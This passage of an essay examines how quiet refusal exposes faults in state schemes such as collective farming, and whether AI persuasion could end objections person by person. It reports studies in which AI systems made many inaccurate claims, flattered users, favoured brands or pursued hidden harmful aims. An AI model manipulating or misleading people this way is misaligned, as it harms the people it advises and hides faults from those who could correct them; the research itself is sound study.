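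The scheme was faulty by the party's own standard of producing more food. National rice output rose from under 242 kilograms per person in 1987 to 293 in 1989, and by 1992 Vietnam was the world's third-largest rice exporter.

### China's return to family farming

Scott tells a similar story about China. After the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1960 campaign to industrialize rapidly, villagers underreported their land and yields, exaggerated losses to theft and spoilage, and kept back grain for local welfare funds. Local leaders often helped them. By 1978, Scott writes, the state could not get enough grain to invest more in industry without risking serious disorder. He grants that China's leaders deliberately chose to reform, but he thinks villagers forced the choice on them, and he says many of the reforms legalized what villagers and local officials were already doing.

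The Chinese state promotes a version of this story. In *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China* (2018), Li retells the legend of Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province where eighteen households are said to have secretly divided their collective's land in the winter of 1978. According to the official account, grain output rose to more than 3.6 times the previous year's, and the rest of the country followed the village's example. Scholars dispute whether the story is authentic.

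The China scholar Jonathan Unger found little sign that villages had initiated the return to family farming. In mid-1983, he interviewed twenty-eight emigrants working in Hong Kong who had recently visited their home villages, as he describes in *The Transformation of Rural China*. Twenty-six of the villages had returned to family farming by the end of 1982. In twenty-four villages, according to his results in *Proletarian China*, officials far above the village had made the decision alone. Provincial leaders had felt pressure to prove their loyalty by embracing reform. The sample is small, and eighteen of the emigrants came from one province, Guangdong, but the result is lopsided enough to take seriously. Officials seem to have imposed family farming on many villages, much as they had imposed collective farming.

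The economist Zhun Xu argues in Monthly Review that this was the general pattern. He points out that in its own early reports, the party proudly described local authorities carrying out instructions from above. He also repeats the economist Chris Bramall's objection that if peasants were organized enough to dismantle the collectives, as the popular story has it, they should have been organized enough to make collective farming succeed. This is a good objection to the legend of Xiaogang, where eighteen households supposedly made a pact, but it has less force against Scott's account, in which peasants wear a system down without organizing.

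Scott and Unger could both be right if they are explaining different events. Years of evasion may have made the leaders willing to consider family farming, and a few places may have tried it before officials ordered the rest to adopt it. In that case, "legalization" describes where the idea came from better than what happened in most villages.

Leadership also seems to have mattered more in China than in Vietnam. According to Li, Chinese planners had already tried contracts with individual households in the early 1960s to help farming recover from the famine. Mao Zedong turned against the contracts, and they returned on a large scale only after he died in 1976 and people who wanted to use them took charge.

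Historians also disagree about how large a fault the peasants' behaviour revealed. Li draws on interviews with 131 former members of production teams in sixteen provinces, who remembered a lot of shirking when teams paid by time. Some workers hit a clod of earth once and walked on, and a few slipped away and rejoined the group on its way home. When teams paid by the amount of work done, the same people competed to do more, though they were sometimes careless. One old villager estimated that a job needing five workers paid by time needed only four paid by the amount of work done. The interviewees were recalling events from at least thirty-five years earlier, and the students and lecturers who interviewed them had often picked their own relatives. But if the memories are accurate, much of the shirking was evidence against a method of payment, which a planner could have changed without breaking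 up the collectives. Eisenman (2014), in *Burying the Commune*, goes further and rejects the view that the communes failed economically.

### Hungary and the Soviet Union

Hungary's communist government left many farmers on their own land in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but told them what to plant, how much to deliver and at what price. Scott, drawing on the historian István Rév, describes how they cheated. Whenever land changed hands, a little of it disappeared from the register, and by 1954 about 1.3 million acres were missing, as much as one of the country's largest counties had under cultivation. Villagers forged birth certificates to gain the smaller quotas allowed to people over 65. They hid sheep in wells and kept pigs under the bed. Local officials went along with it because a smaller quota was easier to fill.

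Deliveries reached their lowest point in 1954, and Rév credits the peasants' resistance with the more liberal policies that followed. The peasants suffered heavily for resisting. By his figures, the government had imprisoned or interned more than a fifth of the village population by 1953.

The timing somewhat supports a rival explanation. Stalin died in March 1953, and that summer the new Soviet leaders made Hungary install a reforming prime minister, Imre Nagy, who eased compulsory deliveries and let farmers leave the cooperatives. So relief began before the worst year for deliveries. The peasants may still have contributed, since Soviet leaders had rebuked the Hungarians for prosecuting so many people, many of them for failing to deliver crops. The relief did not last. Compulsory deliveries ended for good only with the uprising of 1956, and from 1959 a new campaign put most of the country's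 farmland into collectives.

The Soviet state responded to peasant resistance in opposite ways within a decade. In 1921, after peasants had fought Lenin's government to a standstill, it stopped seizing grain and allowed private trade. By 1929–30 they were hiding grain, selling it privately and destroying livestock, and the state again could not get what it wanted. This time Stalin forced them into collective farms. Scott puts the deaths from deportation, execution and famine at ten million, which he calls a conservative estimate.

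In 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about the brutality of collectivization and the coming famine. Stalin replied that the grain growers of Sholokhov's district had sabotaged the state and waged a "quiet" war against Soviet power. He took their refusal as evidence of disloyalty rather than of a fault in his scheme. He approved some grain for the district, which brought its people relief, but he left the scheme as it was.

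Leverage failed too, because Stalin made the farmers suffer the consequences of their resistance. His officials seized grain no matter how little that left the villages to eat. One official said, "It took a famine to show them who is master here". Total output collapsed, but the state controlled a larger share of it.

Refusal therefore puts pressure on a planner only while he needs people's cooperation or is unwilling to do what it takes to manage without it. Raymond, Selden and Zhou (2000) add another condition in *The Power of the Strong*, which compares China and Vietnam. They argue that everyday resistance can contribute to far-reaching change if it divides the rulers. Village officials in Hungary, China and Vietnam often sided with the people they governed. Stalin sent party workers from the cities to supervise collectivization, and the authorities replaced many of them when they sided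 with the peasants.

### False compliance and hidden grain

Quiet refusal often works by giving planners false figures. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials who feared punishment for missing their targets reported enormous harvests. Some had rice plants from several fields crammed into one to impress visitors. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons, but later official figures were about 200 million.

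The state then based its levy on the inflated harvest reports. If a village grows 100 tons and reports 200, a levy of 30% takes 60 tons and leaves 40. In 1959 the harvest fell by about 15%, but the state collected more grain than the year before. In this case, false compliance by officials hid the scheme's failure and made it deadlier. Scott put the death toll at between 10 and 20 million in his 1989 essay, but later wrote that a toll below 35 million was unlikely.

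Hiding grain made matters worse. Early in 1959 Zhao Ziyang, then a party official in Guangdong, reported that villages there had concealed large stocks, and Mao circulated the report. Some villages had hidden grain, but the discovery gave officials elsewhere a reason to disbelieve people who said they had none. Searchers beat starving villagers to make them reveal stores that did not exist. If villages plead poverty after good and bad harvests alike, officials can learn almost nothing from the plea, and a village that is truly starving has no way to convince them.

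The survivors learned from this, and in the years that followed team leaders underreported their harvests. One villager whom Scott quotes said that a team leader told his superiors only what he had to, because an honest report would bring a larger demand the next year. Officials in Beijing, who had earlier received figures that were far too high, now received figures that were too low. Underreporting in the 1960s and 1970s kept people fed, but it also made it harder to see what a better policy would achieve.

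Vietnam's party leaders also received false reports of success. Dang describes how officials in the southern province of An Giang, under pressure to finish collectivizing, set up many collectives just by signing names. In 1985 the province announced that it had basically finished, with 80% of its farmland collectivized. Many of these collectives existed only on paper, and within three years the party had given up compulsory collective labour nationwide.

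### Vaccination and school desegregation

Refusal has also obstructed well-justified schemes. In 1853 England required parents to vaccinate their infants against smallpox, and from 1867 magistrates could fine parents repeatedly for the same unvaccinated child. Vaccination gave good protection against a disease that killed more than 40,000 people in England and Wales in the epidemic of 1871 and 1872. Many parents still refused. Some moved house to avoid the vaccination officer, others paid the fines or went to prison, and opponents organized marches and leagues. Parliament let conscientious objectors apply for exemption in 1898 and made exemption much easier to get in 1907.

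Refusing vaccination could be deadly. Vaccination had lapsed in Gloucester by 1895, when a smallpox epidemic began that infected about 2,000 people and killed more than 400. Many of the dead were unvaccinated children, who had not made the decision themselves.

The parents were wrong about the vaccine's value, but they had noticed real faults in the scheme. Doctors often vaccinated children with fluid from another child's arm, which occasionally passed on syphilis and other infections. The repeated fines hurt poor families most. The law of 1898 dealt with both complaints by replacing the fluid from children's arms with a safer preparation from calves and limiting the penalties. Compulsion was also not the only option. In Leicester, most parents stopped vaccinating, and the authorities kept outbreaks fairly small by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts.

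White Southerners' resistance to school desegregation in the United States offers much less to learn from. The Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954. State governments led much of the opposition openly, so only part of it resembles everyday resistance. That part included laws that assigned pupils to schools one by one, on grounds that never mentioned race, and school boards that admitted a handful of Black children to show they were complying. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1% of Black pupils in the eleven states of the former Confederacy went to school with white pupils. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed all its public schools from 1959 to 1964. Most of its white children went to a private academy, while most of its Black children had no school in the county.

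This resistance had enormous leverage but gave almost no evidence that the scheme was unjust. Most of the resisters objected to desegregation itself, so they would have fought a well-designed plan about as hard as a clumsy one. The federal government overcame them largely with its own leverage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let it withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1968 the Supreme Court rejected plans that claimed to give families a free choice of school but left segregation in place. If someone had talked white parents out of their objections in 1955, Black children would have had their rights years sooner and nobody would have lost a useful warning. The argument about AI has to allow for cases like this one, in which persuading people to stop resisting does good.

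### How often refusal led to correction

Kerkvliet and Dang both tried to explain a policy that had already collapsed. Anyone who starts from a collapse and looks back for resistance is likely to find some, because schemes that survived met resistance too. To learn how often refusal leads to correction, a historian would have to list schemes that met widespread refusal, however they ended, and count the ones that planners corrected.

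Collective farming allows a crude version of that count because, as Raymond notes, it was the norm in communist states. Yugoslavia and Poland largely abandoned it in the 1950s. China and Vietnam took twenty to thirty years to do so. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania kept it until communist rule ended or was about to end. Farmers shirked and evaded in all of these countries, so refusal alone was clearly not enough to end it. The count can't show much more than that, because these governments shared a doctrine, watched one another and mostly answered to Moscow, which makes them far fewer than nine independent cases.

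The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because both peasants and officials had reasons to hide evasion. A colonial district officer who quietly dropped a tax because nobody was paying it may never have written down why. Historians may therefore be missing many small corrections that were made quickly and easily.

The large corrections came slowly and after great suffering. Nearly thirty years passed between the first Vietnamese cooperatives and Resolution 10, and much of the northern countryside was short of food when the party issued it. China kept its collectives for about two decades after one of the worst famines in history. In both countries, the planners had good evidence of the fault and a working alternative to copy long before they acted.

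Raymond and colleagues point out that Chinese and Vietnamese villagers showed surprising strength, but that their victories had yet to secure them any guaranteed part in later political decisions. If the next scheme was a bad one, they would have to start resisting all over again.

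## How far AI can change what a person thinks and does

The argument's third premise is that AI can end objections person by person. The Kedah tithe office might do this by predicting a farmer's objection, answering it in conversation, or using what it knew about him to choose its arguments. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another, and the experiments give much stronger evidence for some than for others.

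Much of the evidence comes from one research group around Kobi Hackenburg, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Most people in the group's experiments discussed politics with little at stake, unlike a farmer deciding whether to hand over rice.

### Predicting an objection

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average shift from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale for one small open-source model, but advanced commercial models gained less than a point.

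The predictor could evidently distinguish better replies from worse ones. That skill helps a persuader, but it differs from predicting that a particular farmer will complain about the weighing and not about religion.

Persuaders often don't need foresight, because they can ask people what they think. In some of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI system each participant's written reasons for their opinion. A planner could do the same wherever people speak freely. But the tithe evaders of Sedaka hid their evasion from officials, and they might have told an official chatbot that the harvest was poor. Foresight would help most with people like them, but paid volunteers with no reason to lie are a poor guide to how well it would work.

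### Answering it in conversation

The 2025 experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved people's ratings 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this difference may be due to length, since a nine-minute conversation can include many more arguments than a 200-word message.

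Until recently, AI was about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found no significant overall difference between the two. Newer systems are more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with increasingly skilled people in four experiments, totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

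The human side had every encouragement. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. The debaters did about eight hours of paid research beforehand, and the best performer won £1,000. The other human persuaders were members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. AI beat all four groups:

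| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The third premise depends mainly on people who start out opposed. Of those participants, 48% supported the position after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. This is a large difference, although someone who started near the middle of the scale needed only a small shift to become a supporter.

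AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems replied almost at once with 294 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead vanished, though by then the debaters had also spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what AI would have said in their place. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

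Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular listener. If that is the reason, AI can achieve much of the effect of personalization without knowing anything about the listener, because the listener picks out the relevant argument.

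Most of the change wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. How much this matters depends on the scheme. A parent who agrees to a vaccination only has to stay persuaded until the appointment, but a farmer who owes a tithe has to be persuaded at every harvest. An AI system could cheaply talk to the same farmer every year, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would keep his opinion changed.

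The participants had also agreed to take part and were earning about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot. Someone who already avoids the tithe agent will probably avoid the agent's chatbot too.

### Fitting the message to personal data

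Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalize the AI's replies in the 2025 experiments. They put participants' initial ratings and written reasons into the AI system's instructions. They trained systems on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party. They also gave those details to the model that predicted which reply would be most persuasive. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

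Everyone in the comparison got some tailoring, because even systems without personal data could read what the participant typed and respond to it. The 0.43 points measure how much it helps to add personal data to the conversation, so they don't show that tailoring an answer to a person is pointless.

Personalization had a larger effect in another experiment. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. For half the participants, the system framed its evidence to suit their values and circumstances. Of these, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Matching the system's speaking style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

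In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short charity appeals and let them give away a ten-cent bonus. In one experiment, appeals that matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised more than generic ones. In the other, appeals aimed at a different kind of reader raised less. A planner who tailors messages using inaccurate data about people could therefore persuade them less than a planner who has no data about them.

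The stock experiment probably shows a larger effect because the researchers had picked three stocks that were about equally good. A small push could change how people ranked them, and a person's values bear directly on which investment suits them. Objections to a scheme may or may not be this easy to shift. A household that can barely choose between two varieties of rice resembles the investors, and good personal data might decide its choice. A tenant who thinks the tithe is unjust is more like the people discussing politics.

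### From opinions to actions

A tithe office needs farmers to deliver rice, whatever they think of the tithe, so it matters whether AI can change what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the campaign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

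The researchers found no significant correlation between how much the conversations changed opinions and how many extra signatures they produced, either across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions or across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the strategy that changed opinions most, giving people facts about the issue, produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. The strategy that produced the largest increase, 23.7 points, let the system mix several methods, such as helping people plan when and how to act or leading them through increasingly specific commitments.

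Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. This limits what the experiments can show about refusal. A supporter who has not signed may need little more than a prompt and a link. A farmer who hides rice from the tithe agent has already decided what to do, and he would lose grain by complying. If the agriculture ministry used such a system to promote its new rice, it might work very well on households that liked the rice but had not yet planted it, and still have little effect on those that had rejected it.

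Giving up money is a harder test than signing, though the sums so far have been tiny. In the fourth experiment comparing AI with people, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI system or a professional canvasser ask them to donate it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

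### People who are already refusing

Vaccination is closer to the cases in the historical record. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, or who were unsure whether their children had been. The parents first rated their reasons for not vaccinating. About a week later, two groups talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which received each parent's main reason and argued for the vaccine. A third group spent at least three minutes on official health leaflets, and a fourth saw no message.

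The chatbot made parents say they were more likely to vaccinate their children, but it did no better than the leaflets. After 45 days its effect had disappeared, while a little of the leaflets' effect remained. Neither increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, though 45 days is not long to arrange an appointment.

Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 72 began that stage of the survey but dropped out before answering the main question, compared with 20 of the other 649. Closing a chat window is a very easy way to refuse, though some may also have had technical trouble or disliked typing. A villager who wasn't being paid to take part would have even less reason to stay.

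A Chinese trial involving the same vaccine had a better result. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a 2024 trial with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, in which parents in half of the school classes got access to a chatbot for two weeks. In those classes, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the others. That is about one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents given access.

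The two trials differ in ways that could explain the results. The Chinese parents had two weeks with their chatbot, and the researchers compared it with usual care, which is easier to beat than a good leaflet. Most Chinese families pay for this vaccine themselves, so some parents may have been putting off the expense or may never have looked into the vaccine. The chatbot also led many more parents to take questions to a doctor or nurse (49.1% against 17.6%), and those conversations may account for part of the effect. Still, about 93% of the parents with a chatbot had neither vaccinated nor booked by the end of the two weeks.

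AI callers were less effective than human callers at getting late borrowers to repay a Chinese lender. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied what happened when the lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers from the start. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. Human callers then took over and closed most of the gap, but a year later the borrowers AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less. They were also slightly more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments.

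Borrowers were less likely to promise to pay when they spoke to AI, and more likely to break the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed to break it. The AI callers dated from around 2021 and were much cruder than current systems, so a modern one would probably do better. But *Everyone is unique (2026)* introduces a benchmark of debt negotiations with many different personalities, on which most of the newer models tested succeed in fewer than 75% of cases. The benchmark can't show whether real borrowers would pay, and they might still feel no obligation to a more fluent AI caller.

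In both the vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues and the debt experiment, some people agreed and then did not act. A parent who says yes to a chatbot and does nothing may have meant it and never got round to it, or may be pretending to comply, like a farmer who registers his land and delivers almost no rice. The researchers can't tell which. In either case, a planner who counted agreements would overestimate compliance.

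AI can also encourage objections. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, and gave them a website with instructions and evidence for appealing against their property tax. Half also got a chatbot, and 78% of those households used it. The chatbot raised the share that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. An appeal is open and legal, unlike most everyday resistance, but the experiment shows that AI, which planners can use to end objections, can also help people press them. However, the increase was smaller among less advantaged households, and it is people with little power who have mostly relied on quiet refusal.

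### Whether true claims persuade better

There is little evidence that true claims are much more persuasive than false ones. If they were, a persuader would struggle to talk people out of a sound objection.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had an AI assistant argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Across four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. When participants never learned which answers were right, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they were given the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one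 67%.

People can see the results of some schemes but not others. If AI talks a household into planting the new rice on low ground, the household will see the rice rot before the harvest. But a farmer who accepts an assurance that his tithe feeds the poor may never find out where it went.

The political experiments are even less reassuring. In the contests with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes of opinion. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

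The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the conditions they tested.

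The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A planner who insisted on accuracy might therefore lose little persuasive power. But a persuader can mislead people with only true claims, for example by listing the real benefits of the new rice and leaving out what happens to it on wet ground.

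### Whether people resist the persuader

Evidence is mixed on whether people are harder to persuade when they know a machine is trying to influence them. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of sales calls in which AI callers were about 80% less successful when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may have got used to AI since 2019, or they may mind a call from a machine more than a message written by one.

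People can notice that an AI is influencing them and still be influenced. In the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants recognized that the system had personalized its arguments, and they reported feeling more influenced. They still moved towards its recommendation, and they rated the system about as trustworthy as other participants did.

Warnings can help, but their design matters. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI system that flattered them, favoured certain brands or used other tricks. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations. A notice shown at the moment of the trick cut this to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand, making them write a response, or doing both had no significant effect. Four in five participants never flagged a trick,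 so the successful notice seems to have made people more cautious without making them better at spotting manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI system with a hidden, harmful aim. Some of them used an interface that named the system's manipulative tactics, explained how each one worked and revealed the aims it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the direction the system was pushing. The content of the warning may explain the difference. People who learn that an adviser is flattering them may still think the advice is good, but they have a reason to reject it once they learn that the adviser is working against them.

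These warnings came from researchers who knew the system's hidden aim. A tithe office would have little reason to interrupt its own chatbot with warnings, so farmers would need them from someone else. If the office meant well, the warnings might have no hidden aim to expose, since farmers would already know that the office wanted their rice.

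## Which ways of ending an objection destroy what it says

A farmer refuses the agriculture ministry's new rice, which grows well on dry ground but rots in standing water, because her riverside plot floods every October. A few months later she has stopped objecting. Whether the ministry has lost a warning depends on why she stopped.

The argument's fourth premise is that ending objections person by person leaves the fault in place and unseen. This is true of only some ways of ending an objection. The table lists eight ways, with two questions about each. The phrase "anyone able to change the scheme" excludes the village official, who may hear every complaint but has no power over which seed the ministry sends.

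| How the objection ends | Does the fault remain? | Does anyone able to change the scheme learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner repairs the scheme | No, if the repair works | Yes, since a repair depends on knowing the fault |
| An official exempts the person | Yes, for people without an exemption | Only if someone counts the exemptions |
| The planner compensates the person | Yes | Only if someone asks what the payments are for |
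| Someone corrects a mistaken belief with true information | The supposed fault never existed | There is no fault to learn of |
| Someone talks the person round by pressure or distortion | Yes | Not from her |
| The planner punishes refusal | Yes | Perhaps, from the penalties or from continued complaints |
| The planner makes refusal impossible | Yes | Only if people complain openly |
| The planner no longer needs the person's cooperation | Yes | Only if someone measures the damage or asks her |

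### The flooded plot

Repairing the scheme would be best. The ministry could supply a second variety that survives flooding, but it would first have to know about the flooding, and it could not learn this from a count of refusals.

Exempting her is quicker. Once the village official lets her keep planting her old rice, she has nothing left to complain about. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives the example of a court excusing a speeding driver because his wife's waters had just broken in the seat beside him. That exemption doesn't show that anything is wrong with the speed limit. Many exemptions for the same reason would be more informative, but only if someone counted them.

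Suppose 6 of 20 households refuse the rice, 4 of them because of flooding, and the official exempts those 4 without telling the ministry. On the assumptions used earlier, the ministry would have put the probability of a fault at 96% if it had seen all 6 refusals. It sees only 2, so it puts the probability at 9%. If the official had sent a list of the exemptions and the reasons for them, the ministry would have learned more than it could from the refusals alone, because the reasons would have indicated a problem on low ground. An exemption can also become part of the scheme, as it did when Parliament exempted conscientious objectors from compulsory vaccination in 1898.

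Compensation can hide the fault for longer. Suppose the official insists on the new rice but pays the farmer every year for the crop she loses. She is no worse off, he meets his planting target, and the seed company makes its sale. The rice still rots every October, and nobody involved has a reason to mention it. Taxpayers and the people who would have eaten the rice bear the loss, but none of them has heard of her plot. Private legal settlements can hide faults in much the same way. Paying is still sometimes sensible. If only one plot in a thousand floods, it may cost less to pay the owner than to breed another variety. But the ministry can't make that choice if its accounts record the payments only as "farm support".

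She may also be mistaken about the rice. Suppose it can survive two weeks under water and her plot floods for only one. If someone tells her this and she plants it, her objection ends and no fault is hidden. The ministry might still want to know that farmers are mistaken about its rice.

Now suppose her plot floods for a month. The statement about two weeks is still true, but it no longer answers her objection. An AI system could use it to reassure her anyway, or mention that her neighbours have all planted and that the bank will notice who hasn't. She gives in and loses the crop. Whether the reassurance corrects or misleads her depends on how long the water stays, which someone has to check. A system without that information might send the same message to both farmers and record both concerns as resolved.

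The ministry could fine her instead. She might then plant the rice, but she would still think it wrong for her land and might say so. The fines would also leave a record that an auditor could compare with a map of the river. But severe penalties give people a reason to keep quiet, and a planner may take a long list of fines as proof of disloyalty, as Stalin did with the grain growers' refusal. Thomas (2024), in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, adds that threats can crowd out people's better reasons for obeying. The state then needs more threats to get the same obedience.

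The ministry could make refusal impossible by buying up all the old seed. Legal scholars call designs that rule out disobedience "impossibility structures", and a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) distinguishes them from automatic fines. Drivers can still speed when a camera fines them for it, but not when their car cannot exceed the limit.

American drivers met a device of this kind in 1973. The federal road-safety regulator required an ignition interlock on every new car as a stopgap because airbags and automatic belts were late, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The engine would not start until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Marist Poll reports that belt use was higher in these cars than in others, but many drivers felt controlled. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw told History that Congress received more letters about the interlock than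 about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. Time's *SAFETY: A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 against the requirement, and Congress abolished it in 1974.

Drivers who could no longer quietly leave their seat belts off complained openly instead, and the planner heard them. They also got rid of a device that made people wear seat belts, so it is hard to count this as correcting a mistake. The scheme was achieving the regulator's aim, and the drivers were objecting to being forced.

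### When the planner no longer needs her

Suppose the ministry leases the farmer's land along the river and sends autonomous machines to sow it. She receives rent but has no work left to refuse, so she loses any leverage she had, much as harvest workers in Kedah lost some of theirs to combine harvesters.

The effect on information is less clear. The machines could record exactly how much rice her plot lost, and the ministry might learn of the flooding sooner than it would have from her. But yield data would not show that she now has no straw for her buffalo, or that she never agreed to give up farming. Automation may preserve evidence that a scheme fails to achieve the planner's own aim but lose evidence that it is harmful or unjust.

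AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom a planner needs to impose a scheme. Village officials in Hungary, China and Vietnam often bent the rules for their neighbours, and an AI system in the same post might apply them strictly. But developers can design systems to refuse some orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

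A rule like this could obstruct a planner who wanted to seize power, but it would do much less to expose an ordinary bad scheme. The farmer goes hungry when the crop fails and the AI system that sows her field does not, so its compliance is little evidence that the rice suits her.

### The older argument about perfect enforcement

Before anyone worried about persuasive chatbots, writers on surveillance asked what would happen if a government could catch every lawbreaker. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, the security engineer Moxie Marlinspike (2013) argued that perfect enforcement would have prevented some good reforms. Minnesota legalized same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had just legalized marijuana, which many people there had used illegally. Marlinspike asked how voters could have decided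 that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it, or that gay couples should be able to marry if nobody had ever seen one.

He doesn't think free speech would have been enough. In his view, people can want only what they know, and they learn more about another way of life by living it than by discussing it. So people who quietly break a rule can show what would happen without it, as well as warn that something is wrong. Vietnamese villages did this when they illegally let households farm collective land. But if every household plants the ministry's new rice, nobody will have a field of the old rice to compare it with.

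The security researcher Schneier (2013) endorsed the argument in *The Value of Breaking the Law*. According to Schneier's later essay, *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, someone first had to try marijuana in private and find that it did little harm. A counterculture followed, and then a political movement. Thomas suggests that lax enforcement of sodomy laws made it easier for gay couples to live together openly, which let other people get used to them.

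Custers compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation. Most departures from a rule don't improve on it, but without them legislators and courts would have fewer alternatives to choose from. He points out that many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. This is weaker support than it may seem, because officials may have stopped enforcing those laws after the public had lost interest in them. The marijuana example also has a weakness, because American states began banning the drug only in the early twentieth century. Even under perfect enforcement, some people would have remembered using it legally.

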